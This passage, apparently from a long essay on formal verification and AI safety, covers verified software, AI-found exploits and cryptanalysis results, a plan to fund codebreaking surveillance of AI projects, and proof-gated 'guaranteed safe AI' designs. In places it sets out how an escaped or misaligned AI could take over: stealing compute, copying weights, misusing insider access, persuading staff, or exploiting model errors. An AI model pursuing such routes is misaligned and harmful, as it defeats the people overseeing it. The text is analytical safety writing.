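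### The proved program and the installed one

A proof about a program protects people only if they run that program. If an AI misreads CPython while copying it into Lean, a theorem proved about the copy may be false of the software people use. Andrews and Zhang test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything, so the assurance that the copy matches the original still depends on testing.

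Without such tests the copies can be poor. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark, SysMoBench, in which AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored near 100% on grammar but only about 46% on matching the code. When researchers asked Claude to describe how one data store keeps its computers in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm. That description passed every check but had little to do with the code.

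Some errors come from the software around the proved part. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, fuzzed a verified Lean version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The proof did not cover this code. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which had marketed its code as formally verified. Cryspen accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith, blocked its account, and published an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

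Both the Anthropic–Theorem project and AlphaProof Code avoid much of this trouble by proving theorems about machine code, the instructions that the processor executes. Their proofs therefore don't depend on the compiler or require copying the program into another language. They still depend on the checker and on the models of the processor and operating system. The checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in Lean, since patched, to get a bogus proof of the theorem accepted in a few lines.

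But machine code differs between processors, and Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM, with a different standard C library from the one in the proofs. The C library, which handles basic jobs such as comparing text, makes a large difference. In Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026), the function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simple library on RISC-V. In the common library on x86, the version that the program selected for its processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps. Even the shortest program has to pass through this code before it starts its own work.

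Leip's project produced what he believes is the first published proof that covers a whole run of such an x86 program. The proof assumes one specific processor, no outside interference, and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash during startup. These conditions are reasonable for a first attempt that began in September, but an attacker doesn't have to respect them and could, for example, interfere from another program on the same machine.

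A proven program protects only the people who install it. Developers of cJSON had made little progress on it for four years when Rogers published his list, and some of the flaws had been reported with a finished patch that nobody had applied. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, by astrangeattractor, predicts that AI will lower the cost of proofs but that organizational inertia may last for some time. It suggests starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and making a concrete plan to get each one adopted. Every update needs a new proof, though cheap AI proofs make that less of a burden than it was for seL4.

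### What the same skills do for attackers

The generation of models that writes these proofs is also very good at breaking into computers. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model made possible. One took control of a computer through the Chrome browser after a single click, another ran an attacker's code on Linux without any action by the user, and a third got past the Android lock screen. Updates close only the flaws that developers know about, so they offer little protection against an attacker who can find new ones.

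Defenders want proofs, and not just fewer bugs, because small risks add up across many components. Suppose a company has 100 components that outsiders can reach, and each has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If the chances are independent, the probability that none has a flaw is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that an attacker has at least one way in.

If the company proved 90 of the components free of such flaws, the attacker's chance would fall to about 10%. In practice, the company would probably prove the small, simple components first and leave the large ones. Suppose the ten left over are programs like browsers, each with a 10% chance of a flaw, while the other 90 each have a 1% chance. Then proving those 90 would only lower the attacker's chance from about 86% to 65%.

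A microkernel like seL4 offers a way around this. If the kernel reliably keeps programs apart, an attacker who breaks into one component can reach only what that component can access, and needs a second flaw to go further. In the example, a 63% chance of getting into some component and a 20% chance of a flaw in the kernel give about a 13% chance of taking over the whole machine. Proving the kernel correct would remove most of that 13% without a proof for any component. The company would still lose whatever the broken component could reach, and it would have to rebuild its systems around the kernel, which is more work than installing an update.

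The alternative is to keep finding and fixing bugs, which AI also makes easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's models found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, but people managed to review only about 6,000. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that sells formal verification, argues that proofs could replace this cycle of patching with steady progress. The argument has some merit, since a proof needs no human reviewer. People would still have to review the specifications, but a good specification remains useful after the code has changed.

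### Would secure software be decisive?

Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to answering Yudkowsky's objection that people cannot check a powerful output. People could not have worked out the guarantee themselves, but they can rely on it without reading 6.5 million lines of proof. The world model is also manageable, because engineers design a processor to follow a written description, whereas nobody designed the weather or the cells that a molecular machine would have to cope with. The AI that writes the proofs can be untrustworthy as long as the specification and the checker are sound.

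Secure software would also remove some of the most obvious ways for an AI to gain power. An escaped AI needs computers to run on, and stealing access to them is quick. If it couldn't steal access, it would have to earn money, rent machines or persuade people to help, all of which give others more chances to notice. The sandbox around an AI whose outputs are restricted is also software, so proving it secure could make escape harder.

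Protecting model weights could matter even more. Training a leading model takes enormous resources, but a thief who copies the weights gets the model without that expense and can remove its safeguards. Good security would limit the most dangerous models to the organizations that can train them. This would slow the spread of dangerous AI, though Yudkowsky's argument is based on the spread of hardware and ideas, which can happen without theft.

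Secure software is not a pivotal act by itself. A developer who trains a dangerous system on its own computers doesn't need to break into anything, and secure software would still run the training job. It would also protect that developer, or a rogue AI with its own servers, from governments or rivals trying to interfere through the network. Chips proven to enforce limits on training might address this, but only if developers or governments agreed to install them.

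Many other routes don't involve a software flaw. An AI can persuade an employee to hand over a password, and the login system will then work exactly as specified. An insider can copy weights they have legitimate access to. AI agents are increasingly insiders too, with permission to change code and run experiments, so a misaligned agent could misuse its access without hacking. A thief can steal a disk or pick up the signals a machine gives off, as Bob worried about the computer on the Moon. An AI could also talk someone into making a dangerous pathogen through conversation alone.

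Defenders could reply that proving software secure needn't close every route to takeover, because making takeover slower and more visible might give people time to react. This is plausible for an AI only slightly more capable than its opponents, but much less so for the system Yudkowsky has in mind, which would look for whichever route people had forgotten. The benefit also depends on how soon the proved programs reach ordinary machines. Anthropic and Theorem needed only a few weeks for their proofs, but an organization may take years to replace its old software, and some devices on its network will never receive an update.

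## Breaking codes and earning money with mathematics

Proofs of security make computers harder to break into. The same ability could also serve someone who wants to break in, and one proposal would use it to police AI development. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* collects Yudkowsky's remarks to Ngo as the opening to a plan. Its author had earlier proposed saving the world with a boxed oracle, and had called that a stupid plan to encourage other people to improve it. The author thought much of it would still work with an AI that produces only machine-readable proofs, as long as the AI was also strong in computer science and people defined its tasks formally. The plan has three stages:

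1. Use the AI to make $100 billion or more.
2. Spend the money, along with technology from the AI, on an international intelligence organization that looks for dangerous AI research.
3. Persuade the people doing that research to stop, and win support for an international ban that somebody enforces.

Stage 1 is partly mathematical. The author suggests finance, materials science, theoretical chemistry and nuclear energy, and wants people to work out in advance which proofs would be valuable. Some answers are worth money as soon as a program has checked them, such as a delivery schedule that is shorter than the one a company uses now. But a program can't confirm that a new alloy will be as strong as the model predicts, or that anyone will buy it.

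In stage 2 the AI would attack the most widely used forms of encryption and find zero-days, software flaws unknown to the software's makers. People would do everything else, including recognizing a dangerous project in the decrypted messages. The author puts the annual budgets of the NSA, the US agency that intercepts communications, and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. The author expects a new agency to be more effective than these because it would have a single purpose and no entrenched bureaucracy.

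Stage 3 involves no mathematics, and the author admits having thought about it much less. The organization would seek recognition as the international body responsible for the problem, while keeping governments from having much influence over its decisions. Friendly enforcement agencies would then stop dangerous projects, and diplomacy would restrain the few states able to run their own. To stop people from building dangerous AI in their garages, sellers might have to supply some advanced hardware only to closely monitored cloud providers. The act would be pivotal only if this stage succeeded, because money and intercepted messages alone would not stop dangerous projects.

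A commenter objected that these were two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. The commenter said that plenty of clever people already look for ways to make money with AI, and that it would be easier to persuade a billionaire or a government to pay. The author agreed, and added that a rich backer could start without waiting for the AI. If the money can come from elsewhere, there is little use for mathematics here beyond breaking codes and finding software flaws.

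Another commenter warned that anyone earning $100 billion this way would attract thieves who wanted to copy the oracle. The author replied that the oracle would have no internet connection and would sit in something like a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, so only a state would be likely to succeed. But the organization would be trying to shut down secret state projects, so it should expect states to try.

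### How to check that someone has broken a code

With a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share one secret key. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a published key, but only the holder of a private key can read it. RSA, the oldest public-key method in wide use, makes both keys from two secret prime numbers. With the primes 83 and 97, it works like this:

1. The owner multiplies the primes and publishes the result, 8051, along with the number 5.
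2. Somebody who wants to send the number 10 calculates 10⁵ = 100,000, divides by 8051 and sends the remainder, 3388.
3. The owner raises 3388 to the power 3149 and divides by 8051. The remainder is 10.

The owner used the primes to find the private number, 3149, which leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 5 and divided by 82 × 96 = 7872. An eavesdropper who factors 8051 can calculate it the same way. Most RSA keys today use a product of about 617 digits, which nobody has publicly shown how to factor. The owner can also sign a message with the private number, and anyone can check the signature with the public number.

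Somebody who has broken a particular key can easily prove it by supplying the factors or decrypting a test message. Cryptographers measure a system's strength by the number of steps in the best known attack, written as a power of two. A system that takes 2⁶⁴ steps to break has 64 bits of security.

### What Claude could and could not break

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two results from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. One was an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if they were large enough. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition held by NIST, the US standards institute.

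HAWK depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had shown that an attacker could exploit a certain hidden symmetry of the grid, a way to rearrange it that leaves it looking the same, as a quarter turn does to squared paper. Nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry efficiently, and Claude found one. Saarinen (2026) explains in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that recovering a key of size n then comes down to finding the shortest distance between points in a lattice of n/2 + 1 dimensions. This still takes exponential time, but the exponent is about half as large as people had thought.

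The attack reduced the estimated number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps per second, that would cut the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Real steps are slower, but the attack recovered keys from a deliberately weakened version within hours. The larger versions intended for real use remain impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could have doubled the size of the keys to restore their strength, but this would have removed most of HAWK's advantage over competing schemes. They withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published.

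The attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person running Claude was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One of Claude's agents had rejected the key idea before another saw how to use it. The cryptographer Matthew Green stresses in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had applied familiar tools more thoroughly than anyone else.

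The other result concerned AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers study shortened versions to estimate its safety margin. Claude improved the best attack on a seven-round version. The old attack had to try 256 possible values at one stage, and Claude found a way to compare data that gives the same answer whichever value is right. The new comparison takes longer to calculate, but the attack as a whole is 200 to 800 times faster.

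The AES attack is still far too slow to be practical. The attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages per second. Neither result required anyone to change software, because full AES remains unbroken, HAWK was only a candidate, and the attack on HAWK does not work on other lattice-based schemes.

AI systems have also made progress on breaking RSA, though not at the key sizes that protect most data. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. This took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 chips running at once. In November, Google DeepMind's agents worked with cryptographers on older 1024-bit keys and reduced the computation needed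 to forge signatures and to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* (Antipov, 2026) puts the reduction at a factor of 3.5, which is less than two bits of security, and notes that a single forgery still took four billion requests.

These published results would not let an intelligence agency read anyone's messages, but the trend is more worrying. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier 2026) describes a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks. Each of the five models tested broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes that previously had no known practical attack. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

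### When the answer is right and still dangerous

By December, AI had found weaknesses in cryptography that people use. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

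Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems or disclosed whether the findings break those systems or only weaken the assumptions behind them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a British official whose agency the NSA had briefed called the discovery new and valid. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had also received a briefing, advising people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common public-key method.

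A checker can establish that an attack is correct, but not that it is safe to release. Suppose people ask Alice's sealed machine for the two prime factors of a bank's key. Only one pair of primes will pass the check, so the AI has no influence over the answer. Anyone who reads the factors can still impersonate the bank, so restricting the AI's choices protects people from a hostile AI but not from a person who misuses its answer.

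Anyone can use a published attack immediately, while defenders need years to replace the systems it breaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms take 10 to 20 years to come into general use. Even a quick replacement can't protect old messages, because spies already store encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later. The attack on HAWK caused no such trouble, because Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and nobody was using it yet.

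Withholding the method does not remove all the danger. Rivals who learn that a weakness exists know it's worth looking for, and the news can also move markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared during the week of warnings. Somebody who had known in advance could have made a fortune. Trading on such knowledge is a plausible way for a mathematical AI to earn money, but it would be a terrible start for an organization that needs moral authority to enforce a ban.

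Not every attack is easy to check, either. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered the key. Nobody can run the AES attack, which Claude found in a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Running code can also expose a false claim. In June four researchers had proposed a much stronger attack on HAWK that depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen used AI to implement it and found that one of the assumptions was wrong, because one step succeeded only 17 times in 2,467 attempts at a very small size and never in 51 attempts at twice that size.

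A proof checker can help verify attacks that are too slow to run, but someone still has to make sure the formal statement is right. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which underlie two of NIST's new cryptography standards. One describes a quantum attack on these standards that would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the proof checker Lean had checked the proofs, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers.

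### Why a secret attack would not last

The December findings show why the planned organization could not easily rely on breaking codes. It would need an attack that stayed unknown to its targets until it had found their projects. But two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so the organization could not expect to be the only one with an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI defended their research partly by arguing that American laboratories are not the only ones doing it, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

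The targets would also be among the first to protect themselves. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and will finish moving their critical systems sooner. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare already uses one of the new post-quantum standards, usually combined with an older method, so an eavesdropper would have to break both.

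An organization that had stored old traffic could still read it and might learn about projects from previous years. It could also watch developers who were slow to upgrade their encryption. This would help it find careless developers, who are an important part of the problem, but it would miss a well-funded team that wanted to stay hidden.

Keeping the attack secret would also leave everyone else exposed. The organization would have to choose between warning the public, which would end its own access, and letting criminals or hostile governments find the same weakness. Spy agencies have long faced this choice. AI Frontiers predicted in September that governments would keep such discoveries secret and might swear an AI company to secrecy. So far, governments have kept the method secret but told people to upgrade.

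### Could AI end public-key encryption?

AI Frontiers argues that AI may make it impossible for strangers to exchange secrets over a public network. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described several possible worlds that differ in which mathematical problems are hard. In Cryptomania, public-key encryption is possible. In Minicrypt, some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, which is enough for symmetric ciphers and digital signatures. However, an eavesdropper there can break any method that strangers use to agree on a key in public. Nobody has proved which of these worlds we live in.

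Public-key encryption gives more reason to worry than symmetric ciphers do. A symmetric cipher only has to scramble its input thoroughly, and designers can add more rounds if it looks weak. Public-key encryption needs a mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut that only the key's owner knows, and people have found only a few families of such problems. The structure that makes the shortcut possible may also give an attacker a way in.

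AI Frontiers adds that code-breaking is easy to train for, because a program can check whether an attack recovered the key, and developers can start a model on weakened ciphers and gradually strengthen them. Human experts have also left a lot unexamined. The main archive for cryptography research received only about 2,300 papers in 2025. Even without a method that defeats all public-key encryption, AI might break individual systems faster than people could replace them.

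In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that had passed earlier rounds of NIST's review, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. AI Frontiers also cites an AI-assisted attack from August 2026 on McEliece, an encryption method almost 50 years old. This is a weaker precedent because, as Saarinen points out, the attack's ability to decrypt messages is a conjecture and nobody has run it from start to finish, even on a toy version.

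Green accepts that AI has plenty of room to make progress against public-key systems, but thinks it is arriving at an excellent time. The world is already moving from RSA and elliptic curves to new methods, so AI can expose bad candidates, such as HAWK, before billions of people depend on them. The systems that survive will deserve more confidence than if only a few hundred people had examined them. He makes an exception if AI defeats all of the hard problems, or if we turn out to live in Minicrypt, a world where public-key cryptography is impossible.

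The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether any public-key method will survive, and neither side can calculate the odds. The evidence since July fits Green's view somewhat better. The undisclosed weaknesses don't affect the new standards, and three of Anthropic's four lattice papers support the approach behind them. But Anthropic also said its results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the new standards use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also shows that an assumption can look safe for decades and still be false.

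Green's argument also depends on finishing the move in time. The US government's deadlines for its most important systems are 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for signatures, and 2035 for everything else. Those dates look late if AI companies are already finding weaknesses in the old cryptography.

### Consequences for safety plans

If Green is right, safety plans can keep using public-key encryption as long as they switch to the new standards and are ready to switch again. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel that saw Anthropic's lattice papers before publication, recommends combining methods based on different mathematics. If two methods each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be only 1%. But a general improvement in AI's mathematical ability would threaten both at once, so the real protection would be smaller.

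If we live in Minicrypt, developers could still encrypt model weights on a disk and sign software updates, and cryptographic checks on AI training could still use signatures and hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. But DeepMind's proofs about Signal would no longer guarantee that messages between strangers stay private.

People would then have to exchange keys in person or rely on an intermediary to hand them out. The intermediary could read every message, and a government could order it to do so. AI Frontiers suggests dividing the job among five providers in different countries so that three would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key. Governments could then find secret AI projects more easily, without a private intelligence organization or a code-breaking AI. They could also spy on anyone trying to expose the government's own dangerous projects.

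Christiano's encrypted box for an untrusted AI would be most at risk. It requires homomorphic encryption, which can't exist in Minicrypt because it could be used to build public-key encryption. Even in Green's world, the box would have to withstand attacks from the AI inside it, which might be better at breaking codes than anyone who had tested the encryption.

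## Requiring proof before an AI may act in the world

In the last section's plans, an AI supplied attacks or designs and people did everything else. Some researchers would let an AI act in the physical world, for example by running a power grid or a laboratory machine, if it first proves that each action is safe. A program would check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI. But a proof about a power grid depends on a description of the grid, and the description can be wrong.

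*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such designs. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each design has a world model (a mathematical description of the part of the world the AI acts in), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's proofs.

### A tank, a plan and a proof

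Suppose an AI controls the drain of a water tank. The water is 80 cm deep, and the tank overflows above 100 cm.

- **World model:** Between 0 and 5 cm of water flows in each hour. The open drain removes up to 6 cm an hour.
- **Specification:** The depth never exceeds 100 cm.
- **Verifier:** It accepts a plan only with a valid proof that the plan meets the specification for every inflow the world model allows.

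The AI proposes to keep the drain shut for four hours and then open it. In the worst case the depth reaches 80 + 4 × 5 = 100 cm, and the drain can then remove water faster than it flows in, so the verifier accepts the proof. If the AI proposes five hours, the worst case is 105 cm, so no valid proof exists and the verifier blocks the plan. A simple backup controller then opens the drain. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup because shutting a system down can itself be dangerous, as with a self-driving car in traffic.

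If a storm brings 8 cm an hour, the proof for the four-hour plan is still valid, but the water reaches 104 cm in the third hour. The paper therefore recommends a monitor that compares measurements with the world model while the system runs. After one hour it would detect water at 88 cm, a level that is impossible under the model, and hand control to the backup. With the drain open, the water would rise by 2 cm an hour, leaving six hours to respond.

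The specification can fail too. It doesn't mention where the water goes, so a plan that floods the street below would pass.

Real systems are much harder to describe, and the paper grades each part of the description by how much safety it would provide. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a set of models fully audited by human experts, or a simplification proved faithful to the laws of physics. Specifications range from the hunches of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people want. The rule for the tank is near the middle because it is written by hand and covers one limited property. Designers can mix grades, for example by using an exact model of the sensors and a loose one of the people nearby.

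Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the proofs with an AI whose abilities are confined. It would learn only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover. A general AI could do the same job, because the verifier checks every proof.

### Blocking an engineered virus at every stage

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already proposed applying the idea to a whole society. Software would carry a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, and computers, drones and laboratory machines would not act without one. The hardware would enforce this, so it would not matter whether the person or AI giving the orders was honest.

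In their main example, terrorists use an AGI to release a deadly virus over a crowded area. Proof requirements would get in the way at each stage:

1. **Design:** The terrorists ask an AI for the virus's DNA and protein shell. A biochemical design AI would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. The chips in data centers would refuse to run AI programs without a safety certificate, and factories would not sell chips that lacked these checks.
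2. **Manufacture:** The terrorists hire a laboratory to make the DNA. Its synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety.
3. **Release:** The terrorists send out drones to spread the virus. The drones would not take off without a proof of safety.
4. **Propaganda:** AI accounts spread the group's message. They could not flood social media without proving that they were human.

The attack fails if any one of the barriers before it holds. If the first three each stopped nine attempts in ten independently, one attempt in a thousand would succeed. But the last two barriers add less protection, because a person could release the virus by hand without a drone, and the propaganda comes after the attack. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first two stages, where somebody must formally define what makes a piece of DNA safe for humans. Anyone who could get to a single old synthesis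 machine without the lock could also bypass the second stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. If no proof of a system's safety exists, the system must be unsafe in some situation consistent with its description, and a powerful hostile AI may find it.

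This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every unproved system will fail. The description may allow a dangerous situation that can't happen in reality. For example, the five-hour plan for the tank has no proof, but it would do no harm in a dry week. A proof might also exist but be too long for anyone to find. Conversely, a system with a proof can still fail in a way that its description leaves out.

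### How much a proof about a model is worth

An imperfect world model weakens a guarantee by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose the AI acts in T steps and has proved that, according to the model, the chance of harm over the whole period is at most e. Suppose also that the model errs by at most d per step, meaning that in any situation the system can reach, the probability the model gives to any set of next events is within d of the true probability.

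Imagine running the model and the real world side by side, matched as closely as their probabilities allow. At each step, the chance that they come apart is at most d, so over T steps it is at most Td. If they never come apart, harm happens in the world only when it happens in the model, which has a chance of at most e. The real risk is therefore at most

e + Td.

With e = one in a million, d = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, this gives 0.000001 + 0.1, or about 10%. Almost all of it comes from the model, so even a perfect proof, with e = 0, would leave a bound of 10%. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula in a footnote: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, it is right for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With the same numbers that is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, which leaves a risk of at most about 9.5%. The simple sum is slightly larger because it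 counts runs with more than one error more than once.

To bring the total down to two in a million, d would have to be one in a billion. Confirming an error rate that low by random testing would take about three billion observations without a mismatch, and the result would apply only to situations like the ones tested.

The true risk could be far below the bound, since many errors in a model are harmless. But an AI that searches for the best plan will tend to find plans that look good because the model is wrong, and a hostile AI would look for them deliberately. So d has to hold in every situation the AI could bring about, not just on average.

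Operators could approve the AI for a short period and then verify it again. The bound over 10 steps is only 0.1%, but over a hundred such periods it adds up to 10% again, unless a monitor catches errors or people improve the model between periods.

A more cautious model avoids the problem by allowing a range of events, as the tank's model does, so that the proof covers everything in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behavior, which nobody can predict accurately. However, a cautious model can severely restrict what the AI may do. Suppose a self-driving car can brake at 5 meters per second squared, and a pedestrian two meters from its path might run at 3 meters per second in any direction. The pedestrian could be in the way after two thirds of a second. To be able to stop by then, the car can go no faster than about 3.3 meters per second, or 12 km/h. Human drivers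 go faster because they expect pedestrians not to jump into the road. A proof that the car is safe at higher speeds would depend on the same expectation.

The paper gives three replies to the worry that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker where the model is less reliable. Second, every safety plan relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a real advantage. Third, an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only how its own plan will go, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. The attacker's knowledge might also be in a form that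 people cannot read or check.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed criticism of both proposals. He points out that no machine in use today has a proof of good physical behavior, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money. Engineers used a verification tool on the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The tool checked that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but it could not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for around 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

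Dickson then argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of a specially simplified cell of two billion atoms. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person could require simulating 36 trillion cells, each more complicated than that one, for years. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

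He expected AI to help with proofs but not soon with models and measurements. AI now helps with proofs to a degree that few people expected in 2024. His doubt about models and measurements still looks reasonable. In the tests described earlier, AI-written descriptions of real software scored only about 46% for matching the code, and software is much easier to describe than a living cell.

His last objection is that a proof about a physical system is hard to pass on to others. Anyone can check a proof about a DNA machine, but the buyer must also know that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, with no altered circuit or hidden backdoor. That requires continuous inspection of the hardware, which manufacturers may resist.

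A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked an extreme version of the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which does not require simulating a human body. A program could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and somebody could prove that the machine never makes anything on the list. This guarantee is much easier to obtain but weaker. It would stop someone from ordering smallpox. It would miss a truly new virus designed by an AI, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's example, because the sequence would not be on the list.

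Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but came to different conclusions. He wrote that formal methods are rare today, but that AI will soon make them easy to use and stronger adversaries will make them necessary. He said experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, which turned out to underestimate its progress. He argued that engineers would not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. He added that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces that matter in everyday life, and that engineers have formal models that build on it.

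The point about design is strong, and it explains why proofs about processors are practical. The point about physics is weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Engineers still do very well with imperfect models. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. But an AI might search for the weak points in a design, which gravity and wind do not do.

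When a reader asked whether he meant to prove that a brain-like AI would always behave safely, Omohundro said his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. Another commenter observed that proving a program resists attack is much easier than proving it cannot harm anything else. The second proof would need a description of everything the program might affect, including unknown bugs in old database servers on the internet.

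### Proofs about large neural networks

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic partway through a PhD on software testing, has similar doubts about proofs for AI models themselves. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He also thinks using a world model doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone must then show that the world model matches reality. He describes the proposal for DNA machines as requiring "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

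He had earlier offered $1,000 for a much easier proof about a network that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. Entrants had to prove, without running the network, how much its answer could change if one pixel became brighter or darker by the smallest possible amount. He was also willing to bet that by 2040 nobody would have proved anything comparable for a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

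One reader proposed a way around the problem. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the rules allowed a change only in the last binary digit. In the reader's design, the network's first layer would turn every value up to 127 into 0 and every higher value into 1. Changing the last binary digit can turn 126 into 127 or 128 into 129, but it never moves a value from one group to the other, so the network's answer could not change. Hatfield-Dodds was willing to pay if it worked, but said it was unlike any safety proof that people care about. The trick illustrates Omohundro's point that designers can make a property easy to prove, but it also shows how little they may learn from such a property about the rest of the system.

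Neither proposal requires proofs about a whole network. Dalrymple and colleagues would check each output without needing to understand the network. Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover knowledge, then have AI turn that knowledge into ordinary code that people can verify. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, so people would keep using networks for those. He also doubts that anyone can restrict AI to being a tool, because a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is best and having a program carry out the answer.

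### An incompleteness result

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every safe action. This appears to be a limit that no amount of computing could overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record.

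Hasan writes each case as a string x that contains the situation, the AI's output and the policy it must follow. The theorem states that, above some threshold n, a consistent proof system with only true theorems can never prove "x complies with the policy, and its complexity is more than n". The argument works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for n = one million.
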